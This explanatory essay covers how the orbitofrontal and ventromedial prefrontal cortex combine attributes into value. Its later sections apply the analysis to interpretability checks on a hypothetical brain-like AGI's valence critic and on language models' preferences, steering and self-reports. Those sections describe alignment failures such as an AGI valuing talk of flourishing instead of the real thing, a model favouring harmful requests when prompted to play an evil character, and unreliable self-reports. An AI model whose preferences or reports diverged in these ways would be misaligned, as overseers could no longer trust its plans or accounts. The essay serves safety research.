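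The result also does not show whether the OFC was comparing total values or separate attributes. Each offer had a flavour and an amount, and the current could have disrupted either kind of comparison. Some animals may not need the OFC for such choices. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues inactivated the medial OFC in rats and found no change in their choices between goods. They had earlier found the same for the lateral OFC.

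### Would natural goods give the same result?

Perkins and Rich's display made it easy to compare the options one attribute at a time. It showed each attribute as a separate bar, whereas a food such as cake doesn't display its taste and healthiness separately. The display also used the same five levels for both options and kept everything in view until the monkey chose.

How attributes are presented seems to affect what OFC neurons encode. Perkins and Rich discuss an earlier experiment in which monkeys uncovered one attribute at a time. When the first two attributes were of the same kind, one from each option, the neurons responded to them in opposite directions, as in a comparison. When the first two belonged to the same option, the neurons responded to them in the same direction, as in a sum. Perkins and Rich suggest that the OFC may integrate attributes before a choice only when information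 about the other option is not yet available.

This could help explain why integration was much more common in the earlier recordings with bundles of juice (43% of responsive neurons), where the alternative was an empty option and the monkey had nothing to compare the bundle with. The two percentages are not directly comparable, though, because the 10% is a share of all recorded neurons at any given time. The T-shirt experiment and the snack auctions also presented one item at a time, and participants had to give a single rating or bid. This requires some overall judgement, even if people don't form one when two foods are side by side.

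Perkins and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Lesley Fellows in which people uncovered facts about imaginary apartments. Healthy participants tended to check one attribute across several apartments, whereas people with vmPFC damage tended to examine one apartment at a time. This suggests that searching by attribute is common and depends partly on the vmPFC, but here too the experimenter had already divided the options into attributes.

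Some goods are difficult to compare attribute by attribute. Padoa-Schioppa points out that apple flavour is neither larger nor smaller than orange flavour, and argues that the only way to compare them is to compute their subjective values. This is a strong objection to the claim that such choices need no values, but a weaker one to attribute-wise comparison, because the brain could compare the subjective values of the flavours, separately compare the amounts, and then combine the results. But a cake and a concert ticket have few attributes in common, so there may be little to compare until the brain has some overall value for each. Perkins and Rich suggest that the brain might accept or reject such options on single attributes, or that these choices might require integrated values. They also note that the evidence for comparison of integrated values is stronger in the vmPFC than in the OFC.

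To test how much the display matters, researchers could teach monkeys a single picture for each combination of sweetness and probability, then record from the OFC while the monkeys choose between pairs of pictures and between pairs of bars. If the share of neurons that encode both attributes of an option stays near 10% with pictures, the bars probably don't explain why neurons tend to encode single attributes. If the share rises sharply, the 2025 result may apply mainly to choices whose attributes are shown separately.

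## Testing for values of combinations, and for cause

A weighted sum misses configural value, which comes from a particular combination of attributes. Pelletier, Aridan and colleagues (2021), in *A Preferential Role for Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, give the example of a snack with both chocolate and peanuts. Because it is sweet and salty at once, a person may like it more than the appeal of each ingredient would predict. Researchers can look for this extra value in ratings, bids and choices, and then test whether the vmPFC is necessary to produce it.

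### The additivity test

Take two attributes, each with a high and a low level, and measure the value of all four combinations. The test is whether

V(high, high) − V(high, low) − V(low, high) + V(low, low) = 0

If value is a weighted sum, the result must be zero, because each level's contribution is added once and subtracted once. A nonzero result means that the attributes interact.

Suppose someone would pay $1.00 for a plain snack bar, $1.80 for one with chocolate, $1.50 for one with peanuts and $2.30 for one with both. Chocolate adds $0.80 and peanuts add $0.50, whether or not the bar has the other, so the interaction is zero. If the person would pay $3.00 for the bar with both, the interaction would be $0.70.

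A gamble fails the test if its value is its amount multiplied by its probability. In the table, the gamble offers 10 or 4 drops of juice with a probability of 80% or 20%.

| Combination | Snack bar (chocolate, peanuts) | Gamble (amount, probability) | Gamble, base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | $2.30 | 8.0 drops | 3.00 |
| High, low | $1.80 | 2.0 drops | 1.00 |
| Low, high | $1.50 | 3.2 drops | 1.68 |
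| Low, low | $1.00 | 0.8 drops | −0.32 |
| Interaction | $0 | 3.6 drops | 0 |

When attributes interact, there is more than one way to divide a value between them. The best gamble is worth 7.2 drops more than the worst. Improving the amount first adds 1.2 drops, and then improving the probability adds 6.0. Improving the probability first adds 2.4 drops, and then improving the amount adds 4.8. The amount therefore contributes either 1.2 or 4.8 drops, and the 3.6-drop difference is the interaction. Averaging over the two orders gives 3.0 drops, but this splits the interaction equally by convention and doesn't measure what the amount contributes.

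Taking logarithms removes the interaction, so whether one exists depends on the scale of measurement. If the high level of each attribute is always better than the low level, some rescaling that preserves the order of the four options will always make them additive. Ratings are especially prone to distortions of scale. A person who avoids the top of the scale will rate the best combination too low, which makes a true sum appear to have a negative interaction. Bids at least have a fixed unit. In the experiment by Cross and colleagues, two $5 items were worth about $8.13 together, so the interaction in dollars was 8.13 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −$1.87.

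Rescaling of this kind cannot remove an interaction in which an attribute changes from good to bad. Sugar, for example, may improve coffee but spoil soup, so a weighted sum would have to give it both a positive and a negative weight.

Interactions are also hard to detect. If each of the four snack bar values has an independent standard error of $0.20, the interaction has a standard error of $0.40, so even the $0.70 interaction would not be statistically significant. The average effect of chocolate has a standard error of $0.20, and estimating the interaction as precisely would take four times as much data. This is one reason the lack of a significant interaction in the T-shirt experiment is weak evidence for a pure sum.

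### Adders and multipliers

People differ in how they combine attributes. To earn the most from gambles over many trials, a person should multiply amount by probability, but many people partly add them, as the monkeys that chose between sweetness and probability seemed to do. One model allows for any mixture of the two:

U = η·x·p + (1 − η)·[γ·x + (1 − γ)·p]

Here U is the value of the gamble, and x and p are its amount and probability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant γ is the weight of amount relative to probability when the person adds. The constant η is 1 for someone who only multiplies and 0 for someone who only adds.

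Suppose one gamble offers a 20% chance of 10 drops and another a 50% chance of 6 drops. With 10 drops as the maximum, x is 1.0 for the first and 0.6 for the second. A pure multiplier values them at 0.20 and 0.30 and chooses the second. A pure adder with γ = 0.5 values them at 0.60 and 0.55 and chooses the first. With this γ, the preference switches at η = 1/3.

In five experiments, 144 people chose between gambles of this kind. The mixture predicted their choices better than pure adding or pure multiplying did. The average η was 0.32, so people leaned towards adding. But individuals varied widely, and 32 had an η of practically zero.

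These differences also predicted an effect that the model had not been fitted to. On some trials, people saw a third gamble that they could not choose. When this gamble was more valuable, people with an above-average η chose slightly better between the other two, while those with a below-average η chose slightly worse. The correlation between η and this effect was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation, but the result suggests that η captures a real difference between people.

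An intermediate η could still mean either that a person blends the two rules on every trial or that they add on some trials and multiply on others. The model also does not show that people who multiply compute a total for each gamble, since comparing the logarithms one attribute at a time would lead to the same choices.

A person who multiplies amount by probability has no single weight for amount, since an extra drop is worth 0.8 drops at a probability of 80% and only 0.2 at 20%. A regression that assumes a weighted sum will give a weight somewhere in between, depending on the gambles in the experiment. Averaging across people can hide the problem further, because the average may describe neither those who add the attributes nor those who multiply them.

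### Objects with configural value

It is hard to tell whether a person is judging an everyday good by its parts or as a whole. Pelletier and colleagues therefore taught people the prices of "fribbles", invented objects that psychologists use to study object recognition. Each fribble has a body and four appendages, and each appendage comes in three forms. Two of the appendages determined the price.

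In the configural condition, the price depended on the pairing. Suppose the two appendages are a horn and a tail, with these prices in Israeli shekels:

| | Straight tail | Curly tail |
|---|---|---|
| Long horn | 30 | 10 |
| Short horn | 10 | 30 |

Each horn and each tail has an average price of 20, so neither part alone predicts the price. The interaction is 30 − 10 − 10 + 30 = 40, and rescaling the prices cannot remove it, because a curly tail lowers the price of one object and raises the price of the other. The real set had six objects, and each relevant part appeared in one fairly expensive object and one fairly cheap one.

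In the elemental condition, each part had its own price. If a long horn was worth 20 shekels and a curly tail 15, an object with both was worth 35. The six objects in this condition had the same total prices as the six in the configural condition.

Participants learned by playing shop owners. They saw an object, had five seconds to estimate its price, and then saw what it had sold for. Each condition had five blocks of 36 trials. In the elemental condition, a semi-transparent mask covered everything except one part, and participants learned the price of that part. They saw the objects unmasked only afterwards, with instructions to add the two prices.

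Participants then bid for the objects while being scanned, earning a bonus for accuracy. Each object appeared for three seconds, and after a pause they entered their bid on a slider. The researchers scanned 55 people and analysed data from 42, after excluding nine for large errors and four for problems with the images. The average error was 2.55 shekels in the configural condition and 2.18 in the elemental one, a difference that was not quite significant (P = 0.065).

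The researchers had preregistered the prediction that, while participants looked at the object, vmPFC activity would follow value more closely in the configural condition than in the elemental condition. They found no value signal in the vmPFC during viewing. During bidding, activity in two parts of the vmPFC rose with value in the configural condition, but no part showed this in the elemental condition. The difference between conditions was significant in one area.

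This difference is less secure than it first appears. In the area where it was significant, activity rose with value for configural objects but fell with value for elemental ones, so part of the contrast comes from the fall for elemental objects. The researchers warn that these separate effects are only illustrative, since they chose the area because the conditions differed there. The result also depends on the analysis. *The value of the whole or the sum of the parts* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, controlled for the accuracy of each bid and found the difference only at a more lenient threshold.

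The perirhinal cortex, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, was another candidate. Damage there makes it hard to tell objects apart by combinations of features, but not by single features. The team had predicted more activity there for configural objects overall, and did not find it (P = 0.46). But while participants looked at the objects, the relationship between perirhinal activity and value was more positive in the configural condition than in the other (P = 0.016 after correcting for four regions). Neither condition showed a significant relationship on its own. The earlier version labels this analysis exploratory, so the finding needs replication.

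Eye movements gave the most consistent evidence that people evaluated the two kinds of object differently. Participants in the scanner and in a separate group of 33 looked back and forth between the two relevant parts more often in the configural condition, and looked at each part for longer at a time in the elemental condition.

### Is the vmPFC an adder?

If the vmPFC added attribute values in general, it should have been active in the elemental condition, where participants had to add two values to answer correctly. Yet the T-shirt experiment had found a vmPFC signal for goods whose value was close to a sum. Pelletier and colleagues suggest that people judge most everyday objects partly as wholes, and that the vmPFC signals in earlier studies reflect this. The T-shirt ratings do not rule this out, because a judgement of the whole shirt could still come close to the sum of its parts. This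 also makes the suggestion hard to test with everyday goods.

Another explanation is that the vmPFC responds to remembered values rather than calculated ones. Participants had seen the price of each configural object 30 times during training, but had never seen a price for a complete elemental object. Pelletier and colleagues compare the elemental condition to arithmetic and the configural one to associative memory. Researchers could separate the two explanations by teaching people prices for whole objects that equal the summed values of their parts. If the vmPFC tracked those prices, memory would explain the signal better than configuration.

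The analysis could also have missed an elemental signal because it tested activity one voxel at a time. Pelletier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this type of analysis missed summed values in the vmPFC that could be decoded from patterns of activity. Their own data were not suitable for decoding, because each price went with a particular appearance and a classifier could have learned the appearance instead of the price.

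### Patients with frontal lobe damage

Brain scans cannot show that a region is necessary for a task. The evidence is much stronger when people who have lost the region can no longer perform the task normally.

Before the scanning experiment, Gabriel Pelletier and Lesley Fellows had given a similar task to patients with brain damage. *The role of the ventromedial frontal lobe in assigning value to objects* (Pelletier, 2020) describes 12 patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the vmPFC and the neighbouring OFC. The comparison groups were 12 patients with frontal damage elsewhere and 24 healthy people. All three groups learned the prices from mock auctions and then chose between pairs of fribbles.

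The researchers measured how strongly the difference in value between two fribbles influenced the choice. In the configural condition, each step of difference multiplied the odds of choosing the better object by about 3 across all groups. The table gives the ratio of this multiplier in each patient group to that in healthy people, with 95% intervals in brackets. A ratio below 1 means that value influenced the patients' choices less.

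| Type of choice | Ventromedial damage | Other frontal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.84) | 0.94 (0.61 to 1.43) |
| Elemental, one part differs | 1.57 (0.34 to 7.06) | 17.20 (3.52 to 84.07) |
| Elemental, both parts differ | 0.93 (0.64 to 1.37) | 1.64 (1.03 to 2.59) |

If each step triples the odds for a healthy person, it multiplies them by only 0.58 × 3 = 1.74 for someone with ventromedial damage. With a difference of one step, the healthy person picks the better object 75% of the time and the patient 64%. The intervals for choices with one differing part are very wide, probably because those choices were so easy that a few errors can change the estimate greatly.

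Patients with ventromedial damage were also less accurate in the configural condition than healthy people (P = 0.01) and the other patients (P = 0.04). In the elemental condition, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups (P = 0.10). This suggests that the region is needed to use configural values but not to use single attributes or their sum.

The evidence for the second half of that claim is weak. Pelletier's thesis explains that to show that damage affects two tasks differently, the difference between the tasks must itself be abnormal. Finding an impairment on only one of them is not enough. In this experiment, the test of whether the groups differed more in one condition than in the other was not significant (P = 0.11). An exploratory analysis that matched the two conditions for difficulty also found no sign of a group difference (P = 0.64), although it used few trials.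 All participants did the configural task first, so practice could have helped the patients on the elemental one.

It is also unclear which step the damage affected. The patients learned the configural prices in two sets of three, training on each set until they chose correctly at least 11 times out of 12 for every pair. They could therefore use configural values when choosing among three objects, and did worse only when all six were mixed together. They could also remember prices for ten minutes, but the memory test used the prices of single parts, so their memory for combinations may still have been poorer.

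The patients' success in the elemental condition does not show that they could add the values of attributes, because they could have compared horns with horns and tails with tails. Participants in the scanning experiment bid on one object at a time, which avoided this problem, but the experiment could not test whether a brain region was necessary for valuing the objects.

Fellows's group found a related pattern with more familiar material. Vaidya and Fellows report that patients with ventromedial damage gave less weight than other people to how competent political candidates looked, but similar weight to how attractive they looked. In a study of paintings, patients gave less weight to emotional content but made normal use of simpler features such as visual balance. Vaidya and Fellows suggest that judging emotion in a painting may require combining a figure's expression with the scene around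 it. This would fit a problem with configurations, but neither study varied combinations directly, and competence and emotion differ from attractiveness and balance in other ways.

Even a clear deficit after brain damage can be hard to assign to one region. In the fribble study, all 12 patients had some damage to the medial OFC, eight had damage to the vmPFC, and six had damage extending further up the medial frontal lobe. A lesion can also cut nerve fibres that pass through the damaged area and connect other regions. A lack of deficit is even harder to interpret. In 11 of the 12 patients, the damage was on one side only, so the other side could have taken over. Patients across the two damaged groups had also had an average of eight years to adapt. The healthy brain may therefore use the ventromedial frontal lobe to add attributes, even if these patients could manage without part of it.

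### Ultrasound and new combinations

Temporary disruption avoids some of these problems, because the brain has little time to adapt and researchers can test the same animal with and without the disruption. In *Activation and disruption of a neural mechanism for novel choice in monkeys*, Bongioanni, Folloni and colleagues (2021) used ultrasound to disrupt macaques' medial frontal cortex, which lies near the midline of the brain.

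The monkeys chose between patches of coloured dots. The colour showed how much juice was on offer and the number of dots showed the probability of receiving it. The monkeys knew some combinations well but had never seen others. They worked out the value of the new patches from the colours and numbers they knew. In an article for the University of Oxford, Bongioanni compares this to a first visit to a Thai restaurant, where a diner who knows beef and oysters can guess whether beef in oyster sauce will be good.

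Scans suggested that the medial frontal cortex was important for these new choices. Its activity reflected a different comparison process for new options than for familiar ones, whereas the OFC represented the values of specific objects. This may help explain why value signals tend to appear closer to the midline in human scans, where people often judge new options, than in recordings from highly trained monkeys.

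The medial frontal signal also resembled the code of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. Here the locations were positions on a map with amount on one axis and probability on the other. Such a map would bring the two attributes together, but to make a choice the brain would still have to work out how much each position is worth. For example, ten drops at 20% and four drops at 50% are far apart on the map but have the same expected value.

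Ultrasound aimed at the medial frontal cortex, but not at neighbouring tissue, changed how the monkeys valued new options. Their valuations moved closer to a simple sum of amount and probability. In the earlier example, this would push an animal away from 6 drops at 50% and towards 10 drops at 20%, which yields a third less juice on average. Bongioanni describes the animals as behaving as though they could no longer combine an option's features into one representation.

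This is good evidence that the medial frontal cortex contributes to combining attributes in new choices. It does not show that the region is necessary for choosing, since the monkeys still made choices and used both attributes. It also does not show which neurons combine the attributes, because ultrasound affects a whole patch of tissue and everything that depends on its output.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how precisely ultrasound works. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation*, a 2021 review, describes its exact mechanism as unclear. Still, *Manipulation of Subcortical and Deep Cortical Activity in the Primate Brain* reports that each of two deep regions in macaques became less closely coupled with the rest of the brain specifically when ultrasound targeted it. Noise and other sensations could distract an animal during stimulation, but researchers can avoid this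 by stimulating before the task. In *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, a 40-second burst beforehand disrupted behaviour for a sustained period, and the effects were gone by the next day.

The monkey results seem to conflict with the fribble experiment. Medial frontal cortex mattered when monkeys faced new combinations, whereas the human vmPFC tracked the value of well-learned combinations and not of new sums. One possible explanation is that both regions are needed when value is not a simple sum. Amount and probability multiply, and the prices of configural fribbles can't be reproduced by adding up their attributes, but elemental fribbles require only addition. This would also explain why the monkeys did something closer to adding after the disruption. The comparison is tentative because it spans two species and different tasks, and the part of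 the medial frontal cortex that the ultrasound reached may not correspond to the areas damaged in the patients.

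## Applying the method to valence in a brain-like AGI

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses the same broad kind of learning algorithm as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make such a system safe, has proposed that a thought's appeal is roughly the sum of contributions from the concepts in it. If this is right, researchers could in principle work out which concepts made a machine's plan appealing. They would face many of the same problems as researchers who divide the value of a food between taste and health, but they would have much better access to the system.

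### Thoughts and the learned critic

In Byrnes's theory, a world model, which corresponds roughly to the cortex, produces thoughts such as plans, memories and imagined events. A learned critic, which he places in the striatum, gives each thought a single number that estimates its valence, or how motivating it is. *Valence & Normativity* (Byrnes, 2023) gives the example of someone in bed who thinks of getting up. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and the person probably gets up. If it is negative, another thought replaces it, probably one of staying in bed.

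Valence belongs to a thought, not an activity. The thoughts "I will go to the gym, as I resolved to at New Year" and "I will go to the loud, smelly gym" can have opposite valences, although both describe the same trip.

The third part of the theory is a set of innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that respond to things like pain, hunger and warmth. Usually the critic's estimate sets the valence, but sometimes these circuits override it. Suppose someone who feels cold goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. On the stairs nothing pleasant has happened yet, so the critic's estimate keeps the person going. When the sweater is on, the innate circuits detect warmth and set the valence themselves. The critic learns by predicting these overrides. In an AGI, programmers would write the equivalent of the innate circuits as a reward function.

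In Byrnes's theory, the OFC, as part of the cortex, would help produce thoughts, and the critic would be elsewhere. The experiments on the OFC and vmPFC therefore don't test the theory directly. They are more useful for showing what can go wrong when researchers divide a value into parts.

### Adding up the pieces of a thought

Byrnes suggests treating a thought as a collection of pieces whose valences add up. If someone imagines a teddy bear on their bed, the valence depends on how they feel about this particular bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on the bed. It also depends on which of these they are paying attention to. In symbols,

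valence ≈ s1·v1 + s2·v2 + ...

Here v1 is the valence of the first piece and s1 is how strongly it features in the thought. This is the weighted-sum model again, with v1 as the weight and s1 as the attribute's score.

Suppose the valences are 3 for this bear, 1 for fuzzy things and −0.5 for things on the bed. If their strengths are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the thought scores 1.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.7. If the person is mostly thinking about the clutter on the bed, the strengths might be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and the score falls to 0.35.

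Byrnes describes the rule both as additive and as "some kind of weighted average". These can give different results when a mildly pleasant detail is added to a very pleasant thought. If the thought is worth 3 and the detail is worth 1, the total value rises to 4 under a plain sum but falls to 2 under an equally weighted average.

### Disliking an enemy, liking the fight

The obvious counterexample to a simple sum of valences is a person who dislikes an enemy but likes the thought of fighting them. Byrnes's example is a supporter of Israel thinking about fighting Hamas. The thought has to include the concept of the enemy, and it becomes more appealing the more the person dislikes the enemy, whereas a simple sum would make it less appealing.

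The test for configural value shows how serious this is. Suppose a person's valences are as follows:

| | Enemy | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 2 | −2 |
| Helping | −2 | 2 |

The interaction is 2 − (−2) − (−2) + 2 = 8, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the thoughts can remove it. The thoughts about fighting have an average valence of zero, as do those about helping, enemies and friends, so the best additive model would give all four thoughts a valence of zero.

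Byrnes's first answer was that "Hamas as the subject of my righteous indignation" is a separate concept with a positive valence, even though plain "Hamas" has a negative one. A reader objected that Byrnes had introduced such concepts after the fact to make the linear model fit, and had given little reason to think suitable ones would always exist. This objection is strong because a linear model with a separate concept for each of the four thoughts in the table can fit any four numbers, so it predicts nothing. Byrnes replied that he had deliberately not justified the claim, and that a weaker version, in which valence is approximately linear under some circumstances, would probably be enough for his purposes.

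In June 2026 he rewrote this part of the essay. He now claims linearity only for the critic's estimate, which he calls the "valence guess". The actual valence equals the guess unless an innate drive overrides it, and an override need not be linear. He thinks people enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat because innate social drives override the guess. For thoughts about avoiding something bad, such as a traffic jam, he suggests instead that the person may mostly be imagining clear roads, which are pleasant anyway, or may alternate between anxiety about the jam and relief at its absence.

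The revision makes the claim easier to test because it now concerns a particular signal. But part of the difficulty remains, since the critic is supposed to learn from the overrides. If the thought of fighting an enemy is repeatedly overridden to 2, the critic's guess should move towards 2. A linear critic can learn this only if the world model supplies activity specific to that combination. Otherwise its guess will stay near zero, and the innate circuits will have to correct it every time.

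Byrnes does not say what determines the pieces of a thought or how strongly each one counts. He says he has neuroanatomical and algorithmic reasons for thinking the guess is linear, but he does not give them in the essay. He admits he has not worked out all the details, and he withholds some as possible "infohazards", information that could do harm if it spread.

### Why the pieces matter for safety

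Byrnes has described a plan for aligning a brain-like AGI that depends on concepts having valences. In his analogy, the person you most admire tells you that the moon is wonderful, and anything that involves the moon, from trading cards to space travel, might then seem more appealing. Similarly, programmers could wait until an AGI had learned the concept of human flourishing, find the activity that represents it, and edit the critic to give that activity a very high valence. They might set all other valences to zero. If the critic is linear, every plan that involves human flourishing would then become more attractive.

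The main worry is that programmers might pick the wrong concept. They could look for the intended one by showing the AGI videos and recording which units become active when someone says "human flourishing". But those units might represent a person saying the words, and an AGI that valued this would have little reason to help anyone flourish. Byrnes accepts that this could happen and proposes further checks, such as studying when the units are active and what they connect to.

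Even with the right concept, a simple sum can give the wrong answer. The thought of a villain blowing up the moon includes the moon, so a simple sum would lead a moon-lover's critic to score it highly. Byrnes expects the thought to have negative valence because the moon is present and then gone, and the drop counts against the thought, but he is unsure of the details. For an AGI, the equivalent is a plan to end human flourishing, which should not get credit for including the concept of human flourishing.

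Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future. His more recent *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes human social and moral drives as a possible starting point instead. But dividing a valence among concepts would be useful under either approach, since it could show whether a helpful-looking plan appeals to the AGI because the plan helps people or for some other reason.

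The method assumes that there is a total value to divide among attributes. Some recordings suggest that the OFC compares options attribute by attribute, which casts doubt on this assumption for some human and animal choices. In Byrnes's design, the critic outputs a total for every thought, but he also thinks that possibilities compete while a thought is forming, before the critic scores it. A preference that acts at this stage could keep a thought from arising, and would not show up in the scores of the thoughts that do arise.

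### Choosing the concepts

In the food experiments, the weights depend on which attributes the researchers include. Full access to an artificial network solves part of this problem, because researchers can record every unit without the averaging that makes a mixed voxel in a brain scan hard to interpret.

The recordings are unlabeled, though, and a single unit rarely represents a single concept. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024) review evidence that the OFC and vmPFC combine value with information about the current task and context. They report that single units in the late layers of deep reinforcement learning networks show similar mixtures. Concepts are therefore more likely to correspond to directions, or patterns of activity across many units.

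Even when the thought and the critic are known exactly, the credit each concept gets depends on which concepts are chosen. If only two units feed the critic, each with a weight of 1, then a thought that produces activity of 1.6 in one and 0.8 in the other has a valence of 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4.

Suppose the concept of human flourishing has the pattern (1, 0), and the concept of people talking about it has the pattern (0.6, 0.8). The thought's pattern is (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8), so it contains one unit of each concept. Flourishing contributes 1.0 and talk about it contributes 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the talk seems to matter more than flourishing itself.

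Another researcher might keep flourishing, (1, 0), as the first concept but choose (0, 1) as the second. The same thought is then 1.6 units of the first and 0.8 of the second, so the credits are 1.6 and 0.8. Flourishing now seems to matter twice as much as the other concept. Its credit changed only because the second concept did, since its pattern, its weight and the total are all the same as before.

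A longer list makes the credits more ambiguous. With all three patterns on the list, the thought could also be 1.3 units of (1, 0), 0.5 of (0.6, 0.8) and 0.4 of (0, 1), which gives credits of 1.3, 0.7 and 0.4. Infinitely many other divisions add up to 2.4.

To choose among them, researchers need evidence about how the network itself builds thoughts. They could compare the network's activity during two thoughts that differ only in whether they involve human flourishing. If the activity differs by (1, 0), the concept's credit in that thought is 1.0, and if it differs by (1.6, 0), the credit is 1.6. But removing a concept from a thought often changes other things too. For example, someone who stops thinking about a friend's health will probably also stop thinking about the hospital.

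### Estimating the weights

Researchers could read the weights of a separate artificial critic directly, whereas they have to infer a person's weights from noisy ratings or choices. They could also test whether the critic is linear by slightly increasing one unit's activity and checking that the score changes by the same amount whatever the rest of the thought contains. This would test Byrnes's claim much more directly than any experiment on a brain.

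Current language models generally make choices without a separate critic that researchers could read, so researchers fit one from the outside. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two open models choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story. They converted the choices into a value for each task, then trained a linear formula to predict that value from the model's internal activity. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the values at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics the researchers had left out of the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

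A linear formula can therefore predict a language model's preferences well. But Gilg and colleagues also found that several formulas could track the preferences even though their directions were at right angles to one another. Such formulas can produce similar results for whole tasks and still differ in how much a particular concept contributes. Weights fitted to people's choices have the same problem. Reading the weights from a real critic would avoid it, because there would be only one set.

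### Varying attention

An attribute can have a small weight in a person's choices because it matters little to them, or because they consider it late or seldom. In Byrnes's formula, the first possibility is a low v and the second is a low s. Researchers can infer only the product of v and s from behaviour, but with full access to a network, they could measure the two separately.

Suppose keeping a New Year's resolution has a valence of 3 and a smelly gym has a valence of −4. If their strengths are 0.8 and 0.2, the thought of going to the gym scores 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6. If they are 0.3 and 0.7, it scores 0.9 − 2.8 = −1.9. The critic is the same in both cases. A safety check that considered only one framing of a plan could easily get the sign wrong, so researchers would need to vary the framing and report a range of scores.

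Context can also change a score without changing the task. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma harmful requests and harmless versions of them, each with a reply that carried out the request. With no special instructions, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower on average under their formula. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the harmful versions scored 1.15 points higher. A similar formula based on a separate program's representation of the same text still scored the harmful versions lower, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. Credits measured while a system is playing one role may not hold when it plays another.

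### Testing combinations

Noise makes configural value hard to detect in people. A network with its random elements switched off has no such noise, so researchers could run all four thoughts through it (fighting an enemy, fighting a friend, helping an enemy and helping a friend) and calculate the interaction exactly. They should do this separately for the critic's guess and for the actual valence, because Byrnes claims linearity only for the guess.

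An interaction in the guess would not show that the critic is nonlinear. If x is the activity that a thought produces and w is the critic's weights, then for a linear critic

interaction in the guess = w · [x(fight, enemy) − x(fight, friend) − x(help, enemy) + x(help, friend)]

The bracket is zero if the world model represents each thought as the sum of its concepts. If the bracket is (4, 4), a critic with weights of 1 and 1 produces an interaction of 8, as in the earlier table, even though the critic only adds. If the bracket is (4, −4), the world model still represents the combined thought as something other than the sum of its concepts, but the two parts cancel when the same critic adds them, so its guess shows no interaction.

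Gilg and colleagues used tasks that combined a subject with an unrelated type of task, such as a maths problem about cheese. They told the model that it loved or hated the subject, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the change in their formula's score and the change in the model's choices. This suggests that one element can shift the value of a whole task, as it would if value were additive. But the correlation does not establish that a love of cheese adds the same amount to a maths problem as to a story, which additivity also requires.

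Even with perfect measurements, researchers could not test every combination. A list of 1,000 concepts has 499,500 pairs, and a world model might contain millions of concepts.

### Intervening

Researchers can change a single pattern of activity in a network, leave everything else alone and run the same thought again, which they can't do in a brain with electrical stimulation or ultrasound.

Gilg and colleagues did this with the direction from their formula. They added the direction to Gemma's activity while it processed one task and subtracted it while it processed the other. Gemma chose a given task about 99% of the time when they boosted that task, and about 1% of the time when they boosted the other. A random direction of the same size had no effect. But the methods they tried had no comparable effect on Qwen, although the formula had predicted Qwen's preferences even better than Gemma's.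 As with decoding from the OFC, a signal that predicts choices well doesn't necessarily drive them.

The size of a change also matters. *Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that small pushes to a model's activity shift its preferences, measured as log-odds, roughly in proportion to the size of the push, but that this relationship no longer holds for larger pushes. This is a reason to be cautious about giving any concept an extremely high valence, although pushing a model's activity is different from editing a critic's weights.

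Editing the weights has its own side effects when concepts overlap. In the two-unit network, suppose programmers want to raise the valence of human flourishing, (1, 0), from 1 to 4. The simplest way is to change the weights from (1, 1) to (4, 1). But this also raises the valence of people talking about flourishing, (0.6, 0.8), from 1.4 to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. This unintended increase of 1.8 is more than half the intended increase of 3.

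Weights of (4, −1.25) would fix this. Flourishing would still score 4, and talk about it would stay at 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.4. But the programmers could make this correction only if they already knew about the second concept and its pattern. Anything else that relied on the second unit would also lose value.

### Asking a model for its weights

It would be much easier if an AGI could report how much each concept contributed. Experiments by Plunkett and colleagues give some reason to think this is possible. They trained GPT-4o to choose by the hidden weights of fictional characters, using 50 choices per character. The model reported its weights in separate conversations, so it could not infer them from choices it had just made. It also could not have relied on common sense, because before this training its reports had a correlation of only 0.10 with the weights it later used.

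Training the model on accurate reports about the original characters also improved its reports of weights that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new characters, the model relied on its existing ideas about what each would want. The correlation between its reports and the weights behind its choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 after this training.

An accurate report that comes from a stored description of the model's preferences may not stay accurate, because further training could change the model's choices without changing the description. For safety, researchers need to know whether the report depends on the same internal processes as the choices.

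Atkinson and colleagues looked for this shared machinery in an open model. They trained 32 pairs of small add-on networks, each pair on the choices of one new character. One of each pair was attached to a version of the model that reported its weights accurately, and the other to a version that did not. Both made good choices. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an add-on mattered for choosing and for reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns of importance was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means the patterns are identical.

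They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of the add-on's effect. This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices tend to share a cause in this setting. But the similarity scores of the two groups overlapped, so researchers cannot yet use the method to determine whether a particular model's report is accurate, as a safety check would require.

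Other kinds of self-report look less reliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tested whether four open models could recognise when researchers had directly altered their internal activity. The models often gave the same report when the only influence was an unusual prompt, even after being told to distinguish the two cases. Their reports seem to have reflected that something was odd, without identifying what.

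### From language models to a brain-like AGI

The language models in these experiments had a much easier task than a brain-like AGI would. By design, each character's preferences were a weighted sum of named attributes. An AGI's concepts would have no names, and its valence might not be a weighted sum. Its critic would also be separate from the world model that produced its words, so the AGI might be unable to describe the critic's weights.

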